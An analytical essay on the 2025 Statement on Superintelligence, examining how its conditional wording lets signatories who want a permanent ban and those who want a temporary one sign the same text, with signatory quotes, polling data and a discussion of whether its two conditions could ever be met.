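# Conditional wording in calls to ban superintelligence: how "never" and "not yet" advocates sign the same text

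## What the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence says and what it leaves open

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter in which scientists, politicians, religious leaders, actors and tens of thousands of other people call for a ban on building AI far more capable than any human. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it and released it on 22 October 2025. Some signatories want the ban to end one day, while others want it to be permanent. Both groups could sign the same thirty words largely because of the phrase "not lifted before". The problem is older than AI. Campaigners who wanted a permanent stop and those who wanted a temporary one have also had to share texts on heritable genome editing, the American death penalty, nuclear weapons and slavery.

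The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes only one demand, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" two conditions hold. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". In a context paragraph above the demand, the drafters acknowledge that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, and note that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. They describe superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They also list the concerns that the effort to build it has raised, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security and human extinction. Their stated purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures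 "oppose a rush to superintelligence", which means that each person who holds this view also knows that the others hold it.

The Future of Life Institute's pages give different dates for the launch. Its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announces a launch "today" but is now dated 27 March 2026. The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025. The signature counts also differ. The newsletter reported almost 65,000 names by the end of October 2025. The signing page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the list of open letters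 had shown 134,015 a month earlier. The signing page's figure is the safer one, and if it is right, about nine in ten signatories added their names within ten days of the launch.

The "never" position is that superintelligence should stay prohibited whatever people later learn about its safety. The "not yet" position is that the prohibition should end once stated conditions hold. Both are views about what ought to happen, not legal categories, since a later parliament can repeal any law, including one written without conditions. Both have many supporters. The institute published a poll of American adults along with the statement. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, and a further 34% thought that it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made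 safe and controlled.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A licence is necessary but not sufficient for hiring a car. The firm has to refuse a driver without one, but it may also refuse a licensed driver, for example because they are nineteen or wrecked the last car they hired.

"Not lifted before" works in the same way. It makes scientific consensus and public buy-in necessary for ending the ban, each of them, so that one without the other won't do. Nothing in the sentence makes them sufficient. It contains no duty to end the ban when both hold, and no duty to keep it. Consider three futures:

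1. In 2030 governments lift the ban, though scientists are still divided and the public is hostile.
2. In 2040 both conditions hold, and governments lift the ban.
3. In 2040 both conditions hold, and governments keep the ban.

Only the first future breaches the statement. A "never" advocate will dislike the second, and a "not yet" advocate who has waited fifteen years will dislike the third, but neither can complain that anyone broke the terms they signed.

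The signatories ask governments not to lift the ban unless both conditions hold. "Not yet" advocates also want the ban lifted once both conditions hold. "Never" advocates want it kept permanently, which includes keeping it while either condition is unmet. Both camps can therefore sign without giving up a belief, though each leaves out the part of its view that the other would reject.

However, the wording slightly favors the "never" camp, because a ban continues unless somebody acts to lift it. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, would favor the "not yet" camp instead.

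### "Until"

Much of the coverage replaced "not lifted before" with a shorter word. Bloomberg Law described a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely", and Transformer also used "until". Hardin's press release opens with a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable" and has public buy-in, though it later quotes the full sentence. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described a ban "unless some conditions are met". Fortune (2025) and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the demand a moratorium, which is a suspension presented as temporary.

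Someone who hears that a road is closed until Friday expects to be able to drive on it at the weekend. If the ban is also worded with "until", the third future seems like a breach, because the conditions were met in 2040 and the ban should then have ended. This may be part of what "until" strictly means, or hearers may only infer it.

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what hearers merely infer by testing whether a speaker can take it back without contradicting herself. "The road is closed until Friday, and possibly longer" makes sense. So does "Superintelligence should stay banned until scientists agree that it is safe, and I would keep the ban even then", though it sounds odd. By this test, the end of the ban is an inference. Hearers draw it because a speaker who wanted the ban to outlast the conditions would have had little reason to mention them. The Center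 for AI Safety's newsletter summarizes the poll as finding that about two in three American adults think superintelligence shouldn't be created, "at least until it is proven safe and controllable". The words "at least" cancel the inference, so the summary is also compatible with the "never" position.

The original wording, "not lifted before", also leads readers to suppose that the ban could be lifted once the conditions hold, and a strict "never" advocate who signs has to accept that impression. "Until" creates a stronger one, because readers will expect the question of lifting the ban to be settled by then, not just open for debate. The difference is probably larger in law. A statute in force "until 1 January 2030" ends on that day without a further vote, and few lawyers would say the wording only implies that ending.

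The institute's report of its own poll is a small example of how "until" can obscure "never" answers. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement" on its safety and controllability. That figure is the sum of the 30% and 34% reported by Transformer, so it seems that nearly half of the people in the 64% had answered "never".

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, objected to the condition more than to the ban. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the text had read "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried about "until proven safe", a phrase that the statement does not contain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised because he had imagined that the drafters added the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange in his blog post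 *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read the clause the same way and doubted that Ball would really have kept quiet. Still, Ball's preference makes some sense. A flat "never" can pass as a declaration of values, but people would need a way to tell whether a condition had been met, and Ball did not see how existing research could continue in the meantime.

### Who lifts the ban, who judges, and what counts as development

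The phrase "not lifted" doesn't specify who would lift the prohibition. It could be the United States Congress, a treaty body, or each government for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt, has published one answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, takes the statement as its starting point (again rendering it with "until") and puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. In effect, those two governments would decide when the halt ends. A signatory who had pictured a worldwide vote could fairly say that they understood "strong public buy-in" differently.

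The statement also does not specify who decides whether its conditions have been met. It has no rule for which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus "broad", or how to measure public buy-in. Whether the two conditions could ever hold is a separate dispute. If a consensus formed in 2040 and fell apart in 2042, the wording would leave open whether lifting the ban in 2043 counted as lifting it "before" there is consensus.

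Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described the judge he has in mind in a podcast debate with Ball, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines. A company would have to show that its system meets safety standards, and independent experts with no financial stake would weigh its benefits against its harms. Ball answered that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark did not dispute the description and said the idea was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech".

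That answer matters to both camps because a drug that passes its trials normally gets approved. If superintelligence were treated the same way, meeting the safety standard would be close to sufficient for permission to build it, which would leave no room for the "never" position. The public would also have little say, since Tegmark's experts decide on safety and net benefit, which covers at most the first of the statement's two conditions. The drug model is Tegmark's proposal for implementing the statement, and the statement doesn't commit signatories to it, so a "never" signatory can reject the model without withdrawing her signature.

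The statement also leaves open what counts as "development". Ball argued in the debate that nobody can learn whether a superintelligence is safe by speculation, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of it and test them under constraint. If that counts as development, the ban forbids the work that could satisfy its first condition, unless a specially authorised group may do it. Ball feared that such a group would become a monopoly, perhaps a global one. If he is right about the need to build and test, a broad reading of "development" brings a "not yet" text close to a "never" text.

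Supporters of a halt can honestly read the statement in very different ways. thezvi takes it to cover an action only if that action has a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. If, as the loudest critics believed in 2025, nothing of that kind was going to happen for several years, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during those years. Scher and colleagues would immediately prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and stop some research into algorithms. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so their limit is below the amount already used for existing systems.

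The institute's texts define superintelligence slightly differently. In the context paragraph, it outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's press release sets a lower bar, "most" cognitive tasks. Ball pressed hardest on the problem of definition. He thought a legal definition would catch systems that most people would welcome, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics. Tegmark replied that safety standards would make a definition unnecessary, because a company would have to demonstrate control of any sufficiently dangerous system, whatever it was called.

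Before the debate, Tegmark had defended the vagueness by pointing out that people rightly wanted to ban child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued that a vague declaration of intent lets people see how many others care, and that specific plans can come afterwards. These are fair defences of a declaration, but they don't help much once someone has to write the plan. The child labour comparison also doesn't address the disagreement between the two camps, because the campaign against child labour, unlike the statement, set no conditions for lifting the ban.

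### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had tried a far more specific text two and a half years earlier. In March 2023 it asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories. The letter specified an addressee, an activity, a threshold and a length of time, all of which the 2025 statement lacks. Like the 2025 statement, it did not commit signatories to resuming training, since "at least 6 months" is only a minimum. But "pause" implies resumption far more strongly than "prohibition" does, and the only condition for ending the pause was that six months had passed. A "never" advocate could have signed the letter, but it offered very little of what she wanted. thezvi, who had declined to sign, later judged that the letter did harm, because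 opponents used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI as having wanted to stop everything in 2023.

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, followed in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. They could do so while continuing to build more powerful systems because the statement does not call for a ban, and so it does not address when a ban should end.

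## Who signed, and what they said about when the ban should end

The people who signed the call for a ban agree on little else. According to thezvi, the Future of Life Institute put ten names at the top of its list: AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Virgin founder Richard Branson; conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; and former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley. The Duke and Duchess of Sussex, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed. So did the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, according to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*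 pointed out that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign the call for a ban.

Hardin quotes eleven signatories in the institute's press release. None says that the ban should be permanent or that governments would have to lift it once there is scientific consensus and public support. Most do comment on whether superintelligence is worth building at all, which is the closest they come to saying when the ban should end. The table sorts the prominent signatories on Hardin's list by what they said in the release.

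| Group | Treats superintelligence as something people could build once it is safe | Rejects the goal | Does not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Bengio, Russell | | Hinton |
| Religious leaders | | Johnnie Moore | Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti |
| Populist conservatives | | | Bannon, Beck |
| Politicians and security officials | Jon Wolfsthal | Mary Robinson | Mullen, Rice, Mark Beall |
| Writers and actors | | Stephen Fry, Yuval Noah Harari | Joseph Gordon-Levitt |

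This evidence is limited because the quotations are all a short paragraph or less, and the institute chose which ones to send to reporters. Someone who rejects the goal today also may not want the ban to last forever. Still, the table gives reason not to guess a signatory's view from their politics or religion, since even the two evangelical leaders are in different columns.

### AI researchers

Bengio comes closest to the "not yet" position. "To safely advance toward superintelligence," he wrote, scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether because they pursue the wrong goals or because someone misuses them. He added that the public needs a much stronger say. These are roughly the statement's two conditions, and Bengio presents them as steps toward building superintelligence. He doesn't say that governments would have to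 allow it once the conditions are met.

Russell wrote that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the text's call for a "prohibition". He probably has in mind something like aircraft certification, where regulators must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, which people don't usually call a ban. On that reading, as with Tegmark's comparison to medicines, a system that passed its safety tests would normally get permission, though Russell doesn't mention public buy-in.

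Hinton signed, but Hardin does not quote him. Hinton has warned repeatedly that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but we can't tell from those warnings what he would want if scientists removed the danger.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed a text he would have written differently. According to thezvi, he wanted to avoid the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for quarrels between people who agree about nearly everything. His differences with the text were not all that small, however, since he has reservations about both of its conditions for ending the ban. In the comment he added to his signature, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, he writes that a consensus of scientists would not be enough, just as a consensus of alchemists in the year 1100 could not have guaranteed a potion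 of immortality. He also thinks that the public should not have a veto over progress, and that leaders may need to take bold action without its support.

The point about alchemists is compatible with the statement, which doesn't say that consensus would be enough. The objection to a public veto is harder to reconcile with it, because the statement requires strong public buy-in and Soares seems to think that buy-in sometimes shouldn't be necessary. He signed anyway, and wrote in his comment that the public is right to object to the race.

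Another signatory quoted in the post, Tsvi, nearly refused because of the conditions. He wrote that the statement "sounds like it would be ok" to build superhuman AI given some consensus and public support, but he thinks it would be too dangerous even in many of those cases. He signed because he agreed with its literal meaning, writing "I technically agree with the statement as worded". He is probably the closest of the researchers to the "never" position, although he stops short of saying that building it would be too dangerous in all cases.

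The post's writer, by contrast, supports an international agreement so that nobody builds superintelligence "before it can be done safely". The post also offers model comments for people with other views. One is for those who think never building superintelligence would be "an immense tragedy" and want a pause until it is safe. Another is for libertarians who normally dislike waiting for public approval. Signatories can put their own exit conditions next to their names, but people who read only a headline about Prince Harry won't see them.

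thezvi, who signed as well, wants the risk of everyone dying to be "very low" first, but not zero. He also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, another signatory, who wrote that building superintelligence with "anything like our current level of understanding" would be insane. Ladish's objection is to building it now, and he leaves open what a better understanding would change.

### Religious leaders

Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, was among Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, took his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. Moore wants companies to develop powerful AI tools quickly, but he opposes autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that no one knows how to control. He called the creation of superintelligence "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral,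 but also completely unnecessary".

Research might remove the danger, but it is less clear that it could remove the immorality. Moore's published words fit two readings. He may think that creating such machines is wrong even if they are safe, in which case a scientific consensus on safety would not resolve his objection, and his position is close to "never". Or he may think that creating them is immoral because nobody can control them, in which case better science could resolve his objection.

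Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said in the press release that AI companies were out of step with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what "religious leaders feel is right". The statement's conditions for ending the ban depend on the public and scientists, but not on religious leaders. A signatory's moral objection could therefore keep the ban in place only if enough of the public shared it.

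Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters". He does not say whether he would accept a machine that people built slowly and could control. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI, signed the statement, but neither Hardin nor the reporters who mention him quote him on it. He seems to have said nothing publicly about when the ban should end, and we can't infer his view from his faith.

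### Bannon, Beck and Allen

Beck discussed the statement at more length than most signatories. A few hours after the launch, he interviewed Max Tegmark, the institute's president, on his radio show, published as *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements*. He read the sentence aloud twice, conditions included, and told his listeners, "That's all you're signing." He said that AI was nothing to fear as long as people remained its masters, but that superintelligence would make slaves of them. He said "it has to stop" but did not say whether it could ever resume.

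Tegmark gave Beck two comparisons, and Beck didn't choose between them. One was human cloning, which Tegmark said people stigmatised so heavily that it never happened. The other was the approval of medicines. A listener thinking of cloning will expect the ban on superintelligence to last indefinitely, while one thinking of medicines will expect it to end for any system that passes the tests.

There is even less evidence of Bannon's position. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) featured him and Beck most prominently, but Hardin and Gizmodo name him without quoting him. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported that four months before the statement, he had called the leaders of the AI industry "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" on his podcast, *War Room*. The remark shows alarm, but not what he thinks the law should be.

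In May 2026 Bannon joined more than sixty Trump allies in a letter asking the president to have AI vetted before its release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Signing the letter doesn't show that his position on superintelligence is "not yet". Vetting has little point unless some products can pass, but a person can want ordinary AI products inspected and still want superintelligence never to exist.

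Joe Allen, a former colleague of Bannon's, is now a senior fellow at Humans First, an advocacy group concerned with AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Neither he nor Bannon seems to have said on record whether a ban on superintelligence should ever end.

### Politicians and security officials

Rice, Mullen and Crowley signed, but the press release and the main reports of the launch contain no comment from any of them. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said only that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger", which is much milder than the prohibition he had signed. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, went further, writing that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity" and that she wants "human-centred AI" instead. She objects to the pursuit itself, but does not say whether anything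 could change her mind.

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under Obama, in effect set his own condition for ending the ban. He said that "until and unless developers and their funders know" that the technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". This requires only developers and funders to be sure, without the broad scientific consensus or public involvement that the statement requires. "Unleashed" also suggests releasing a system, whereas the statement prohibits developing one. Wolfsthal looks forward to "the benefits of AI and AGI", and some people use AGI (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably with superintelligence.

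Mark Beall, a former US Defense Department official, warned about superintelligence "without proper safeguards" but did not say what he would think of it with them. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, used language from both camps in a single paragraph of RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wrote that the common-sense response is to prevent the development of superintelligence "outright", and in the next sentence explained that this was why he had signed a call to prohibit it "until" there is scientific consensus and widespread public consent. He probably saw no conflict, since both camps want governments to do the same thing as long as nobody knows how to control such a system.

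### Writers and actors

The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence an "unknowable and highly risky goal". "By definition", he wrote, it would produce a power that people "could neither understand nor control". If that is true by definition, there can never be a sound scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built controllably, so Fry could accept the ban's conditions and still expect it to be permanent. This differs slightly from the "never" position, which would keep the ban even if superintelligence turned out to be safe, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

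The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a more cautious claim about the danger. He wrote that superintelligence would "likely break the very operating system of human civilization" and is "completely unnecessary". The word "likely" leaves room for new evidence, but "unnecessary" leaves less, because even a safe superintelligence could still be unnecessary.

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, was mainly worried about the companies' motives. In HitRecord's *Why would you want to build an AI that's smarter than humans* he asked why companies couldn't build one tool to cure diseases and another for national security. He answered that a single product that does everything, including imitating people and seducing their children, will make more money. Proof that the system was controllable wouldn't address this complaint, but public support might, since he also wrote that most people don't want what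 the companies are offering.

### What the organisers wanted

Tegmark told Beck that the aim was to let worried people know "you are not crazy" and not alone. Many had told him that they kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites. A long list of computer scientists would not have been enough to reassure them. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that earlier arguments about AI had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". O'Brien describes recruiting Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while Trump's own staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Tegmark hoped to attach so much stigma to racing towards superintelligence that the American government would step in.

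In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark divides people who worry about AI safety into those who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and those who don't want to race at all. Both groups had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and he wrote that making the public aware of the difference was "a key goal" of the new text. He invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, but none did. One employee of a top company told Tegmark he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. Tegmark offered such people a conditional signature, which would count only if a chosen number of colleagues also signed.

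So the statement unites "never" and "not yet" advocates and excludes people who want to build superintelligence as soon as they think they can do it safely enough. Some "not yet" signatories may agree more with the excluded group than with Moore or Fry about the long-term future of AI, but they agree with Moore and Fry about what governments should do now.

Judging by his remarks, Tegmark is nearer to "not yet". He wants no full superintelligence "until it can be devised to meet the agreed-upon safety standards", and he adds that people still dispute whether this is possible. In his debate with Dean Ball, he said that if people could build it safely in 20 years instead of three, they would be better off using controllable tools in the meantime. He has also described the goal as a ban on "unsafe/unwanted superintelligence", which matches the statement's two conditions. Labenz, a "not yet"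 signatory who signed because he opposes a rush, does not share Tegmark's plan. He dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines and would accept one only if there were nothing better.

### How the drafters chose the wording

The drafters don't seem to have explained publicly why they wrote "not lifted before". The best indirect evidence comes from a different statement, which had no exit conditions. In *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, Ishual and colleagues describe asking AI safety researchers to sign a short text in favour of banning superintelligence. Some who wanted a ban refused. Their reasons included that they wouldn't support a "permanent ban" and that the text had no clear mechanism for lifting the ban.

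Ishual and colleagues replied that no politician can make a ban impossible to overturn. They wanted one at least as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. They argued that every ban already has a default way to end, through scientific consensus and public support for ending it. They conceded that this route could keep a ban in place too long. The Future of Life Institute's two written conditions are nearly the same as this default.

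Writing the conditions into the statement may have helped it gain signatures. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* says that the institute's text seemed to deal with the earlier reasons for refusing. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, two other signatories say they had held off on earlier calls to "pause AI" before signing this one, which they also describe as a pause. But the conditions nearly kept Tsvi from signing, and Ball said he would have kept quiet about a flat "never". Nobody has counted how many people the conditions attracted or put off.

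A commenter on Ishual's post, who had circulated the institute's text privately before its release, thought the drafters had secured some of the major signatories before showing the text more widely. If so, the conditions may partly reflect what the most prominent signatories were willing to sign, but the commenter was guessing about a stage of the drafting that came before their own involvement.

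## Whether the two conditions could ever be met

Some signatories feared that governments would declare the conditions met too easily, while critics worry that nobody could ever meet them. If the critics are right, a ban that "not yet" advocates signed as temporary would be permanent, as "never" advocates want. Whether the conditions can be met depends largely on how people measure scientific consensus and public buy-in, which the drafters left open. Scientific consensus looks reachable on some measures. Public buy-in is harder, because a minority that refuses on principle could withhold it indefinitely.

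### Scientific consensus

The drafters asked for consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which is a prediction about what its builders will do. Agreement that it can be done safely would not be enough. Civil engineers might agree that they know how to build a safe bridge over a certain river and still expect the one being built to collapse, because the contractor is nearly bankrupt and the inspector is related to him. Likewise, scientists who had worked out on paper how to control a superintelligence would still need to know who was going to build it, how rushed they were, and who was checking their work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of likely American voters, used a weaker condition, consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably".

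"Safely and controllably" also combines two requirements. Suppose scientists agreed that a system would treat people well but not take orders from them. It might be safe, but nobody would control it, so their agreement would not satisfy the statement.

Neither word comes with a numerical threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doesn't think anyone can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe. He wants builders to cut the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. Max Tegmark gave an example of such a level in his debate with Dean Ball, which Shapira hosted. He said a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years before it may start building a nuclear reactor. He also said AI researchers are nowhere near meeting such a requirement. He and three MIT students estimated how often the most popular proposal for controlling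 a superintelligence would fail, and in their most optimistic scenario it failed 92% of the time.

It also matters which scientists are counted. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. Asked what one thing worried them most, about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named aligning or controlling AI. Most named misuse, misinformation, jobs and other familiar harms, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

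The survey does not show that 97% of AI researchers expect superintelligence to be safe. A respondent who worries most about unemployment may also believe that nobody knows how to control a machine far more intelligent than people. The questions were about AI in general, and respondents answered them in the summer of 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. Tegmark told Ball that most scientists who work on controlling superintelligence agree that they have "no clue" how to do it. He could be right about those specialists even if most of the field rarely thinks about the problem.

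Other surveys show no consensus. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% had ambiguous views, 21% were positive and about 10% were sceptical. Tech Brew (2025) reported, apparently from an early release of O'Donovan's results, that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

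Some experts would reject the question of whether superintelligence will be built safely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, so they could hardly affirm that someone will build it safely. If they count as dissenters, they could help keep a ban in place on something they don't believe in. Leaving them out would give the decision to people who take superintelligence seriously, many of whom have spent years warning about it or trying to build it.

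There are at least three ways to establish whether a consensus exists:

- **A survey** is the most literal measure, and anyone can repeat it. But only 7.6% of the researchers whom O'Donovan's team invited took part, and a small change in the question could produce a different majority. O'Donovan and colleagues object to a well-known 2023 survey for this sort of reason. It asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and in their view the request for a number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.
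- **An assessment panel**, like the one that reports on climate change, would review the evidence and publish its degree of confidence. Somebody has to choose the members, though, so an argument about whether scientists agree could turn into an argument about who sits on the panel.
- **A regulator's finding** would give a clear answer on a particular day. Tegmark's "FDA for AI" would work this way. But a few officials could approve a system that half the field thought reckless, and their approval would not be a consensus.

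A panel seems to fit the statement's wording best, since it can report how many experts disagree and why. None of the three methods determines how many experts can dissent before a consensus is no longer "broad". Further research might meet a threshold of three-quarters of the relevant experts, but a threshold of 97% may go unmet however good the research is. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for superintelligence, the scientists best placed to judge will be among the last to agree.

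### Public buy-in

The institute's main evidence on public opinion is a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They added that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents rated specific benefits and risks, and said how companies should develop such AI, if at all.

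The pollsters classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette puts the "never" share at 30%, which confirms Transformer's figure and leaves 34% for "not until safe". The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) lists 64% as the total for both answers in its highlights, but a later sentence applies the 64% to people who want scientific agreement first and adds "never" as an additional group.

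The institute also reports that only 5% support the status quo, by which it means wanting superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counts 16% as "bought in" under current conditions by adding the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want to race to superintelligence. That figure covers everyone outside the 5%, including people who would let companies carry on as usual and people who weren't sure.

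Polls from 2026 suggest that the public likes restrictions but is less sure about bans. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and "strong public support", 9% disagreed, and 24% weren't sure (rounding takes the total above 100%). More respondents, 83%, wanted a shutdown mechanism in powerful AI systems. The pollsters asked only how far people agreed, so someone who wanted a permanent ban would probably have agreed with the conditional one, and the results don't show how many did.

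In June the AI Policy Institute (2026), a research and polling group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. *The AI Safety Majority*, its summary of the results, reports that 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems, while 21% preferred the ban. But when the only alternative was no rules, 63% preferred a temporary ban and 17% preferred no rules. Many people who support a ban may therefore want it mainly because they think the alternative is no rules.

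Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came closer to testing refusal on principle. In July, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. The rest did not necessarily agree, since some may have taken neither side, and the question was about AI in general. None of these polls measures how many people would still refuse superintelligence if scientists agreed that it would be safe, the refusal that separates "never" from "not yet".

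A scientific consensus might itself create public support. The Future of Life Institute reports that when the pollsters asked who should decide about advanced AI, Americans put international scientific organisations first, with national government agencies a close second. People who trust those scientists might change their minds if the scientists did. But Bryson Gillette also found that one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

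Companies may try to win the public over more directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, remembers hearing people at OpenAI say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI". The statement he signed does not require the public to be well informed, so support won through advertising could count toward buy-in. Better information might reduce support for superintelligence. Among people who scored well on the pollsters' quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored badly.

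All of these polls were of Americans. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, written by a signatory, argues that everyone on Earth would share the risks of superintelligence while the benefits would go mainly to the United States and China. It calls for a global consensus before anyone builds superintelligence. If consensus means a worldwide majority, a few very large countries could supply most of it over the objections of smaller ones. Under a rule requiring a majority in every country, one country's public could keep the ban in place for everyone by opposing development.

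### How a minority could make the ban permanent

If the 30% of Americans who answered "never" would refuse on any evidence, support for superintelligence could not exceed 70%. Reaching two-thirds of the whole public would then require support from about 95% of the other 70%, and reaching a bare majority would require about 71% of them.

More generally, if a share *n* of the public always refuses and the threshold is *t*, then a share *t* / (1 − *n*) of everyone else must agree. If *n* is larger than 1 − *t*, the threshold cannot be met even if everyone else agrees.

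| Share who always refuse | Highest possible support | Needed from everyone else for 50% | Needed for 60% | Needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 56% | 67% | 74% |
| 20% | 80% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| 30% | 70% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| 35% | 65% | 77% | 92% | Impossible |

Getting 95% of any large group to agree about a new technology is close to hopeless. In the survey, 16% were already in favor. Winning over all of the 34% who said "not until safe" and the 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous would bring the total to 66%, just short of two-thirds. Advocates would also need some of the people who had no opinion.

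A "never" advocate therefore doesn't have to persuade most people. If "strong" means two-thirds and a third of the public remains opposed, the conditional ban becomes permanent in practice, and she has kept to the terms she signed. A "not yet" signatory who was thinking mainly about laboratory research might not have expected this.

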